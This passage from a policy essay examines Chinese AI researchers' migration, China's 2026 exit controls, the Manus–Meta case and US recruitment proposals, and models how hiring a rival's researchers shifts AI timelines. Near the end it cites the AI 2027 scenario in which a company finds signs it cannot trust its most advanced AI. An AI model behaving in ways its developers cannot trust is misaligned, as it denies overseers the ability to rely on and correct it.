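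Surveys give much larger numbers. Of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities who answered Xie and colleagues in the winter of 2021–22, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. An advocacy group formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest commissioned the survey, and respondents were self-selected. Xie and colleagues say this probably exaggerates the harm. As with the Russian scientists who told interviewers they would consider North Korea, thinking about leaving does not mean they will go, and 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

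A smaller piece of evidence, the high share of recent appointments among professors of Chinese descent, deserves less weight than it has received. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States had taken up their posts since 2018, and presented this as a sign that older ones had been driven out. But the same data show the group growing by about 10% a year since 2000. At that rate, the group doubles in a little over seven years, so about half its members would be newcomers even if nobody had left.

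### Rules or atmosphere?

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used online résumés to study people who had not yet published anything. They compared the choices of ethnically Chinese students with those of other students before and after 2016. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and those who did enter were 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in America published 8% to 11% less and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

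The timing makes it hard to blame a particular rule for the decline, which began around 2016, with the presidential campaign, two years before the China Initiative and four before Proclamation 10043. The decline also affected people whom neither measure targeted, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people who were probably Chinese American. It was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states, although visa rules are the same in every state. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were responding to hostility they perceived. The announcements of 2025, most of which the government never carried out, may therefore have deterred nearly as many students as a real ban would have. For the same reason, repealing a rule won't quickly bring people back.

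Most of the scientists who felt this pressure stayed and kept working, but many changed subjects. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second and moved further from their old subjects. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. In less sensitive fields, switching subjects made up for the lost money. It did not help in fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, where the rivalry with China is sharpest and scientists were most likely to drop out.

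Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine and biology, where scientists with past Chinese co-authors published nearly as many papers as before but drew about 10% fewer citations. The fields that suffered most in the United States also grew more slowly in China, so the break in collaboration may have held back both countries, though a comparison of fields cannot prove it. Gang Chen stayed at MIT after the charges against him were dropped, but he moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. The United States therefore lost the use of his semiconductor skills, even though China did not gain them.

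## Can leading Chinese AI researchers still be recruited?

While American policy was discouraging some Chinese scientists from coming or staying, China began to stop some of its AI researchers from leaving. Whether a foreign recruiter can still hire a Chinese AI researcher depends mostly on where the researcher is. Many already live abroad, and others are students who have not yet chosen a country to train in. China's new controls fall mainly on a third large group, who work at Chinese companies and have never studied or worked outside China.

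### Researchers already in the United States

The best count of Chinese AI researchers already in America comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) starts from an older sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China, a rough sign of origin, and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

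The sample has only 100 researchers. If it is representative, the true share of such researchers who went to China is probably between about 5% and 18%. Even 18% would be a modest loss over six years that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and Proclamation 10043.

The ten matter more than their number suggests, as did the Soviet mathematicians who left. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and many American startups now build on them.

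The sample is also getting old. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are professors and 41 work for companies, more than half of those at the seven largest American technology firms. Many of the people AI companies now compete for were undergraduates or younger in 2019, and they may behave differently. A doctoral student at the University of Texas, quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, guessed that 70% of the AI researchers in the student's circle stay and 30% return to China. That is only one person's impression, but it concerns the younger group. Yao Shunyu, a prominent researcher at OpenAI, has since become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent.

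Skillen's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that Silicon Valley still often pays two or three times what China's big technology firms do. But ten years ago a researcher who returned to China usually had to give up working at the front of the field, and that is no longer true. American recruiters have already recruited this group once, so the task now is to keep them, and the United States controls most of what would drive them away (visa delays, suspicion, stalled promotions).

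### Students choosing where to train

Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about researchers who have not yet come to the United States. In the 2019 sample, 56% of the Chinese-educated researchers were working or studying in the United States and 37% in China. The Paulson Institute, which built that sample, did the same for the 2022 conference and found that researchers of Chinese origin had risen from 29% of authors to nearly half. Over the same period, the share of all authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%.

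The 2022 study did not give the share of Chinese-educated authors who had stayed in China, but dividing the share of all authors at Chinese institutions by the share educated in China gives a rough estimate. This assumes that almost everyone at a Chinese institution is of Chinese origin, which seems true because the same method gives 38% for 2019 (11% divided by 29%), very close to the measured 37%. For 2022 it gives 56% or slightly more (28% divided by nearly half). So most Chinese-educated authors were probably in America in 2019 and in China in 2022.

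This doesn't prove that fewer students were going abroad. China's universities were producing many more good AI researchers, so the share who stayed could have risen even if the number who left held steady. The pandemic also closed borders in between. Still, the change is consistent with the long fall in the number of Chinese students in America, and it probably hasn't reversed since.

Students remain the easiest group to recruit. The travel approvals reported in the news apply to founders, executives and researchers at companies, so the main obstacle for a recent Tsinghua University graduate with an offer from Stanford is getting an American visa.

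### Staff who never left

DeepSeek, whose R1 model set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, has become the test case for how far a Chinese lab can get with people trained in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records authors' affiliations. They could trace the careers of 201. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, and for 31 of them it lasted a single year.

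In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers, after two more DeepSeek papers had brought the total to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. Among those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% had ended up in China.

The update is wrong to treat that last figure as evidence that America trains researchers who then leave, because everyone in the study was an author of a Chinese company's paper. A Chinese student who went to Stanford, joined Google and stayed there could not have been in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and tracked them over time, which is the right way to find out how many leave, and they found that few did. The DeepSeek studies are good evidence that a leading Chinese lab has little need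 for people with foreign experience.

DeepSeek may need researchers with foreign experience even less than the studies say. OpenAlex can merge the records of people who share a name, and some of its entries look wrong. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek authors whose current employers include Boston Children's Hospital and a health company. One of the nine with the longest American careers appears only as "B. Zhang". Wenfeng Liang is listed among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although DeepSeek's founder of that name studied and made his career in China. Mistakes like these give people foreign careers they never had, so the true share who never left China is probably higher than 53.5%. They also inflate the citation counts that the studies use to rank authors with American ties as the most accomplished.

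Thirty-one people are credited on all five of DeepSeek's early papers, and 31 are credited on all seven. Anyone credited on all seven is also credited on the first five, so if the two counts followed the same rules, they are the same 31 people. Papers sometimes credit staff who have already left, but DeepSeek seems to have kept most of its core group together through two years when other AI companies would have liked to hire from it.

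### What Chinese law allows

China could already stop such people at the border. Article 12(5) of its Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, bars citizens from leaving if a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, decides their departure may endanger national security or interests.

State Council Decree 841, in force since September 15, 2026, adds a narrower ground for exit bans. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they violate export-control, technology-trade or other rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The article limits bans for other offenses, such as obtaining a passport by fraud, to three years, but sets no limit for these violations.

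Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Song and Guan, of the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the authorities need an actual violation and cannot act on a person's occupation or employer alone. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, reads the article in its note *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security even if they have broken no particular rule. The wording supports Song and Guan. But the disagreement hardly matters for a researcher at the airport, because Article 12(5) already gives the government the wider power.

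The violation may also be easy to commit. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad, and to look closely at employees who join foreign competitors. If sharing tacit knowledge in conversation does count as an export, an engineer who answers detailed technical questions in a job interview with a California company may have broken the rules before leaving China.

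The decree gives people some protection by requiring the department that imposes a ban to tell them in writing the ban's factual and legal basis and how to challenge it. But the department need not do so where notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and officials could easily invoke that exception for AI. Someone banned without notice might first learn of it at the border.

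Another regulation, State Council Order 837, took effect on July 1, 2026, and covers companies that move their people. Under its key provision, Article 13, investors may not use postings abroad, cross-border technical guidance or overseas training to transfer technology whose export China prohibits, and they need permission if China restricts it (translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*). *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), by the Hong Kong law firm Charltons, lists AI among the fields where a Chinese partner's know-how may now need an export license. It also notes that "investors" include individuals living in China, and that the government can review the later sale of an overseas business as well as its creation.

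Order 837 therefore applies to a founder who opens an office in Singapore and sends the engineers there. It doesn't seem to apply to an engineer who resigns from Alibaba and takes a salaried job at an American company, because the engineer isn't investing in anything. To stop the engineer, the Chinese government has to rely on the exit rules or on pressure that no published rule describes.

### What officials and companies reportedly do

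That pressure began before either regulation. DeepSeek staff started handing in their passports in March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The justification was that they might know state or commercial secrets, and it was often unclear whether the company or the government had made the rule. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that travellers would leak technical information, or that America would detain executives to use as bargaining chips.

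Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to go abroad if the government considers them strategically important. Some private-sector engineers previously only had to report their trips (heise, *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*). In late September, Bloomberg reported that some AI and chip executives had learned that their spouses and children also need approval, even for short trips. Bloomberg cautioned that this is not a complete ban and that the rule may not cover every restricted person's family, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026).

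These reports all rely on anonymous sources. Newspapers in several languages repeated Bloomberg's story, so their coverage does not confirm it. The reports are still believable because China has long applied similar rules to nuclear scientists, some academics and managers of state companies. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules affect or how officials choose them. The Next Web writes of several thousand researchers being affected as the rules spread, which would be many more than a few dozen top researchers.

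The rule on families goes further than Article 4 of Decree 841, which does not cover relatives who have broken no law. The rule may also be the most effective of the restrictions. A researcher allowed to attend a conference in Vancouver could stay abroad, but that is much harder when a spouse and child in Beijing need the government's consent to follow. Shahram Amiri's return to Iran suggests how strong the pull of family can be.

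### The Manus case

A company can also hire researchers by buying their employer, but in 2026 China showed that it could undo such a purchase. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta bought it for about $2 billion in a deal announced in late December 2025, and China's Commerce Ministry opened an investigation in January.

In March, regulators called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports this and adds that former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office in the meantime. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according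 to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, and concluded that a company that moves its legal seat abroad will remain within Beijing's reach if its founders, research or core technology have ties to mainland China. In August Manus announced that it would separate from Meta, and by early September it was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

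The government barred the two founders from leaving China six months before Decree 841 took effect, so it did not need the new decree to do so. But the ban could work only because the founders were in China. They had gone to Beijing at regulators' request, and the next founder in their position may well decline. Chinese border guards could not stop the employees in Singapore, any of whom could presumably still have accepted a job at an American company. A recruiter who wants people from a Chinese-founded firm will probably do better hiring them one at a time, outside China, than buying the firm, though hiring them individually breaks up the team that made them worth having.

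### Who is still within reach

Foreign recruiters can still compete for Chinese researchers who live abroad, for students, and for some of the engineers whom Chinese companies have already posted overseas. Senior staff at Chinese labs are mostly out of reach. Someone at DeepSeek who is on the government's list needs official permission to travel, may have handed over their passport, and would probably have to leave their family behind. Someone who isn't on the list can apply for a visa like anyone else. But recruiters can't see the list, and an approach from an American company might get a person added to it.

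Even without the exit controls, recruiting from these labs would have been slow. Most of DeepSeek's traceable authors have never lived abroad. An American employer would have to persuade them to work in a second language for a government that might distrust them, and then pay the H-1B fee. Higher American salaries give the employer an advantage, but Chinese companies have been bidding too. Semafor reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has offered its AI team special stock options, and that a Chinese robotics startup advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist. Exit controls don't stop engineers from moving between companies within China, so employers still have to pay to keep their staff.

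### What the controls may cost China

The controls could deter some of the people China most wants to attract. A researcher in California considering an offer from Beijing now has to ask whether they could leave again, and whether their spouse could visit parents in Vancouver. Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers returned to China, but one of them founded Moonshot. If the controls had deterred even two or three of the ten, China might have lost more than it would gain by keeping many ordinary engineers.

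Returnees also seem to help the people around them. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* links one additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17% gain in the quality of nearby local scientists' work. Some of that gain may reflect returnees choosing places that are already improving. Still, the study suggests that if fewer scientists came home, researchers who never went abroad would also be hurt.

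Ambitious people may also leave sooner. According to Fortune (2026), some founders will probably set up in Singapore or the United States from the start, because a company based in China has trouble getting American money and chips, and one that moves later can expect the treatment Manus got. Engineers also have a reason to go early, since leaving is much easier at 24 than after they become important enough to need permission. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

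We can only guess how large these losses will be, because the wider approval requirements are only months old and people who decide against going home don't announce it. In America after 2016, a hostile mood put off many students whom no rule targeted, which gives some reason to expect losses here. If Chinese researchers abroad react to Beijing's controls in the same way, many who would never have needed a permit will stay abroad.

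Requiring engineers to get approval for travel helps China immediately by keeping them in the country, while the harm from founders who leave early and researchers who never return will build over several years. A government that expects the AI race to be decided soon could reasonably accept that trade.

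## Would hiring a rival's AI researchers slow dangerous AI?

*Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*, published by rebuilding.tech and written by Jeremy Neufeld of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, proposes that the United States recruit foreign AI researchers. Its premise is that a few exceptional people can decide which country leads in a technology. It combines the old motives of exploitation and denial, since hiring the best people can secure a lead and "denying a rival just a few top minds" can make the rival less competitive.

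Under the proposal, Congress would create an Office of Talent Assessment in the Defense or State Department. The office would build a database of leading foreign researchers, partly by asking scientists at military laboratories whom they rate most highly. It would vet and approach the best of them, and help them find jobs, housing and schools. It would have 80 green cards (permits for permanent residence) a year for recruits, and more for their families. Neufeld wants the office to experiment with its offers, and notes that Paperclip did better once it sent Germans to recruit Germans. The office would target researchers from other countries as well as China.

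Part of this needs no new law. The Defense Department already has 100 work visas set aside for some of its research projects, and in recent years it has used only about 30% of them.

The other main text is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, signed by President Biden on October 24, 2024. The memorandum made helping foreigners with AI skills enter and work in the United States a national security priority. It directed three departments to use "all available legal authorities" to bring such people in quickly, after vetting them, and other officials to study the world market for AI talent and look for ways to speed up visas for people in sensitive technologies. The New York Times compared this to Paperclip, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Talent War... Like a 'Second Operation Paperclip'*. But the talent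 provisions aimed only to make America more competitive and did not mention weakening a rival.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026. It directs agencies to hire AI specialists faster and to set up a reserve of outside experts, but it has no provision for attracting anyone from abroad. The talent office did not exist by the spring of 2026 either. In *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld*, Neufeld (2026) was still asking Congress in March to authorize it and the 80 green cards. He also warned that the $100,000 H-1B fee was hurting recruitment. The fee would probably have kept out most of the 14,000 people with doctorates whom universities and other employers exempt from the visa cap hired from abroad between 2017 and 2022.

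Neufeld's historical evidence for denial is thin. He credits the 1992 act for Soviet scientists with keeping crucial expertise from rogue states, although only about 450 scientists used it. His main recent example is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who earned a doctorate at MIT and wanted to stay in the United States but could not get a green card. Arikan went home and invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in radio signals, which the Chinese company Huawei used in its 5G technology. Neufeld thinks the United States would lead in 5G if Arikan had stayed. But Arikan published the codes in an open journal in 2009, and Huawei's engineers could have read them there wherever he lived. Arikan's case is a good argument for giving green cards to graduates who want to stay, but it does not show that recruiting someone keeps an idea from a rival.

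### Two countries and one raid

The delay formula covers only the program that loses people. For the recruiter, the same reasoning runs in reverse. A program that adds a share g to its effective research labor works (1+g)^λ times as fast, so it finishes sooner:

time saved = T × (1 − (1+g)^(−λ))

Suppose that a leading country is two years away from a dangerous AI capability and its rival is six months behind, roughly the gap Lohn sees between American and Chinese models. Suppose also that the two programs are the same size, that λ = 0.5, and that the leader hires people who supply 5% of the rival's effective research labor. The leader saves 2 × (1 − 1.05^(−0.5)) = 0.048 years, or about two and a half weeks. The rival loses 2.5 × (0.95^(−0.5) − 1) = 0.065 years, or about three and a half weeks. The leader's advantage grows from 26 weeks to 32, but the world's first dangerous system arrives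 two and a half weeks earlier.

The result depends on who hires whom and what the recruits then do. The figures below are rounded to the nearest half week.

| Who moves, and to what work | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead | First arrival anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's researchers join the leader's program | 2.5 weeks sooner | 3.5 weeks later | 32 weeks | 2.5 weeks sooner |
| Rival's researchers do harmless work in the leader's country | no change | 3.5 weeks later | 29.5 weeks | no change |
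| Leader's researchers join the rival's program | 2.5 weeks later | 3 weeks sooner | 20 weeks | 2.5 weeks later |

In the last row, a Chinese company hires American researchers while the United States is ahead. This delays the dangerous capability as long as China does not overtake, but it also narrows the American lead by nearly six weeks, which no American official would welcome. Under these assumptions, no transfer of researchers between the two programs both widens the American lead and delays the first arrival of the capability.

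The proposal also seems unlikely to produce a raid as large as 5%. If a third of the 80 recruits a year worked on AI and half of those came from Chinese labs, the office would take 13 people a year from those labs. If Chinese labs employ 3,000 researchers on *frontier AI* (the most capable models at a given time) and each recruit does the work of five, China would lose about 2% of its effective research labor, which would delay its program by about nine days. To cause a seven-week delay, each of the 13 would have to do the work of about 25. That is possible, since Riehl's dozen specialists probably saved the Soviet uranium program 6 to 12 months, but they knew how to do something that nobody else there could.

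### If compute is the bottleneck

Researchers also need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Liang Mong-song could not overcome the limits of SMIC's machines, and a shortage of chips might similarly make AI researchers matter less.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). They used data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If σ is well above 1, a lab can make up for missing chips with more researchers, or for missing researchers with more chips. If σ is near 0, extra researchers add almost nothing without more chips.

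Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about whether compute can replace researchers, depending on how they measured compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs shifted their spending toward it, which gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. But the biggest models grew so fast that each large experiment became more expensive, and when Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a lab could run, σ was about zero. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They do not claim to know which estimate is right.

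The value of σ matters a good deal for China, whose labs have trouble getting enough advanced chips. If σ is near zero, a Chinese lab has more researchers than its chips can keep busy, so losing a few would barely slow it. An American lab with more chips would get more out of the same people, so hiring them would mostly speed up the leader. If σ is high, skilled researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and losing them would hurt China more than the formula suggests. DeepSeek became known for training good models cheaply, which is some evidence that σ is high.

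Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) takes a middle position. It sets λ at 0.6, then halves it to get an exponent of 0.3, because it attributes half of software progress to compute for experiments. Its plausible range for the exponent is 0.15 to 0.6. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, before any such adjustment.) At 0.3, the raid speeds up the leader by a week and a half and delays the rival by two weeks. Forethought also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from growing compute. If compute keeps growing whatever happens to the researchers, the effects shrink to about five days for the leader and a week for the rival.

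So a compute bottleneck makes recruitment both less effective and less dangerous. Under these assumptions, the first arrival still comes sooner, but only by days.

### Knowledge that travels without people

A rival can replace some of what it loses without hiring anyone. Researchers publish papers, companies release open-weight models, and engineers anywhere can study both. Lohn adds that a rival can also use theft and *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China must compete by illegitimate means because it is weak in capital, talent and semiconductors. If Mahmood is right, recruiting that worsened China's talent shortage would probably lead to more theft.

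The best reply to the objection that a rival can copy the leader's work is that copying keeps the rival behind. By the time a distilled model comes close to matching the original, the leader has a better one. Researchers who change jobs also still take with them knowledge that the papers leave out, such as how to rescue a huge training run that is going wrong.

But this reply weakens the case for recruitment. If the rival makes much of its progress by copying, its date depends on the leader's. Suppose the rival would stay about six months behind the leader if it lost no researchers. A raid that brings the leader's date forward by two and a half weeks then brings the rival's forward by the same amount, which cancels most of the rival's three-and-a-half-week delay from losing its researchers.

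AI companies may also be making their tacit knowledge easier to copy. Lohn observes that firms are writing down how they work so that AI agents can use the information. Keeping a complex machine running takes engineers with decades of experience, but once their knowledge is written down, a hacker can steal it. The weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied could not write their craft into a textbook, but AI labs have a strong commercial reason to try. If a lab succeeds, rivals will have less need for the lab's researchers.

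China can also train replacements. The Decoder reported that the country has set up more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs at over 300 universities since 2018. Most of their graduates will never train a frontier model, but DeepSeek has shown that a leading lab can rely mainly on people who trained in China. If the rival immediately replaced half of its lost labor, its delay would fall from three and a half weeks to under two.

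Lohn doubts that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. He thinks American companies want the most capable system at any cost, while China wants its cheap, freely available models to reach as many users as possible. If so, China is unlikely to build the most dangerous systems first, and hiring its researchers would do almost nothing to delay those systems.

### Spies, returnees and retaliation

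Some recruits might be spies. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). That January, senators urged the expulsion of thousands of Chinese nationals who work at or visit Energy Department facilities, out of concern for the Genesis Mission, the government's large AI program (The Washington Times, 2026). The office that Neufeld proposes would therefore struggle to place a Chinese recruit in the most relevant laboratories.

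Neufeld answers that a recruiter can choose people who pose little risk, have some counterintelligence staff check them, and take care not to scare them off with suspicion. This has some merit, because an intelligence service can easily send a volunteer but can't easily get a foreign office to pick a particular person out of thousands. But choosing well doesn't protect recruits from pressure later. Lohn says that China has used coercion as well as money to bring AI researchers to China, and a recruit with parents in Chengdu is vulnerable to coercion for years.

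Recruits may also go home with what they have learned, as ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers did. A returnee's technical secrets probably lose value fast, because a rival six months behind would soon discover many of them anyway. The ability to plan and run a large program stays valuable longer, as Qian Xuesen's career shows. Granting permanent residence on arrival would help keep recruits from leaving. Neufeld cites research in which each extra year of waiting for a green card lowered new PhDs' stay rate by more than five percentage points.

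China could respond to recruitment by stopping more of its researchers from leaving. A stalled American bill for Russian scientists suggests how announcing an offer could prompt a rival to do this before anyone can accept. The bill, which the physicist and congressman Bill Foster introduced in May 2025, would admit up to 3,000 Russian scientists a year for four years to strengthen American science and weaken Russia's. T-invariant's *Brains Won't Drain Themselves* reports that no committee has considered it, and that Russians in the natural sciences can hardly get visas even for a conference. One scientist who had tried to leave Russia wanted Congress to pass the bill quickly or drop it, fearing that the security services would detain people as a precaution while it debated.

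The Chinese government already restricts foreign travel by many senior researchers at private labs, so a new American recruiting office would risk less by provoking further restrictions on them. But a program named after Operation Paperclip might persuade the government to treat students as strategic too, and the office could then lose the chance to recruit them.

China could also spend more. If it lost 5% of its research labor, it could hire 5% more people or start a program of its own, and the plan its legislature adopted in March 2026 already includes a new immigration system for foreign technologists. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, treats the contest as one between systems rather than a race for individual scientists, and thinks openness has been America's main advantage. Universities and companies that welcome Chinese students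 attract many of the same people a recruitment office would, without the government publicly claiming to take them from a rival.

### Does a wider lead buy safety?

Someone can favor recruitment while accepting that it brings dangerous AI sooner, because they think a responsible country should build it first, with enough of a lead to make it safe before a rival catches up. The Biden memorandum made an official version of this argument, holding that American leadership lets like-minded countries "collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents".

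In the worked example, the raid adds about six weeks to the lead, two and a half of them because the leader reaches the dangerous system sooner. If the leader uses all six weeks to hold back, the system arrives about three and a half weeks later than it would have without the raid. If the leader uses two-fifths of them, it arrives on the original date, and if the leader uses none, it arrives about two and a half weeks earlier.

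For a lead to slow dangerous AI, the leader has to be willing to stop while it is ahead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives one scenario two endings. An American company finds signs that it cannot trust its most advanced AI while a Chinese competitor is close behind. The company presses on in the "race" ending and holds back in the "slowdown" ending. The endings start from roughly the same premises, so the difference comes from what the people in charge decide. A scenario isn't evidence of what would happen, but this one shows how much the argument for a lead depends on that decision.

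The leader also has to be ahead of every competitor that could pressure it to keep racing. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and hiring Chinese researchers does not widen one company's lead over another. It may even narrow that lead if the recruits join the company in second place. A company that is one month ahead of an American competitor and seven months ahead of a Chinese one can slow down for only a month before losing its lead, unless the government or an agreement slows both American companies.

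Last, a few more weeks have to be enough to help the safety work. The lead argument is strongest here, because weeks near the end may be worth more than the weeks given up earlier. Researchers can then test the dangerous system itself instead of guessing at its faults, and can use nearly as capable AI to help. If so, it could be worth losing two and a half weeks now to gain six then. But someone would have to commit the leader to using those weeks for safety work, ideally before the recruits arrive. Otherwise, the recruits are just more people building the system. Hiring them to work on safety from the start would avoid this problem, provided that they do that work and that it doesn't also speed up the leader.

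### When AI does much of the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research, which was becoming less true by late 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising by roughly 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI.

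Both numbers are uncertain. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR calls the 80% a guess. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence for this.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless changed their forecasts because of this study. If METR is right, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than stop using AI ones.

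Their forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast from the same project, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it expected less speed-up from AI before then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. Three months later they moved the dates sharply.

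Taken at face value, the 1.7 figure shortens the leader's remaining two years to 14 months, and each recruit then brings the date forward by less. At λ = 0.5, progress 1.7 times as fast requires 1.7² = 2.9 times as much effective research labor. If AI labor simply adds to human labor, people supply only about a third of that total, so hiring 5% more researchers adds 1.7% to it and saves under four days, compared with two and a half weeks without the speedup. If AI instead multiplies what each person can do, 5% more people still means 5% more labor, and the leader saves about ten days.

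Some recruits may still become more valuable for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, with better AI steadily shrinking the share that only humans can do. While some of those tasks remain, the pace of research depends on the people who can do them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can already complete very large programming jobs when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas, so the remaining human tasks might be those that need new ideas or are hard to check. A recruiter would therefore have more use for people who are good at choosing which experiments to run than for programmers. Once AI can do the last of these tasks too, a recruit's value falls to almost nothing.

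Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is more cautious about how much a large number of AI researchers can do. Some experiments cannot start until others finish, and a million researchers are useful only if someone can divide the work among them without duplication. A lab can therefore have more researchers, human or artificial, than it can use, and for such a lab, gaining or losing an ordinary researcher makes no difference. Someone who knows how to organize thousands of AI agents could be very valuable, which fits the earlier finding that skill in weapons programs lies largely in teams and the people who run them.

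Trammell also points out that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave a lab and found a competitor. Offering a green card won't recruit them either. As AI takes over a rival's research, hiring the rival's scientists will do less to slow it, and governments will have to rely on restricting the chips the AI runs on and securing the leader's own models.

Automation could, however, briefly allow the leader to slow a rival by hiring its researchers without speeding up its own work much. The leader would probably automate its research first, after which it would gain little from new human staff, while the rival would still depend on its human researchers. If the rival automated half a year later, losing 5% of its labor in the meantime would delay it by only about five days, and it could shorten that delay by renting or copying better AI.

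The same automation could make a small lead much more valuable. Forethought's median guess is that AI able to replace every human researcher would at first speed up software progress to eight times its 2020–2024 rate, with a range of 2 to 32 times. At eight times that rate, an extra six weeks of lead would equal about eleven months of progress at the old rate. This would make the lead more useful to a government that intends to wait, but also more tempting to one that plans to press ahead.

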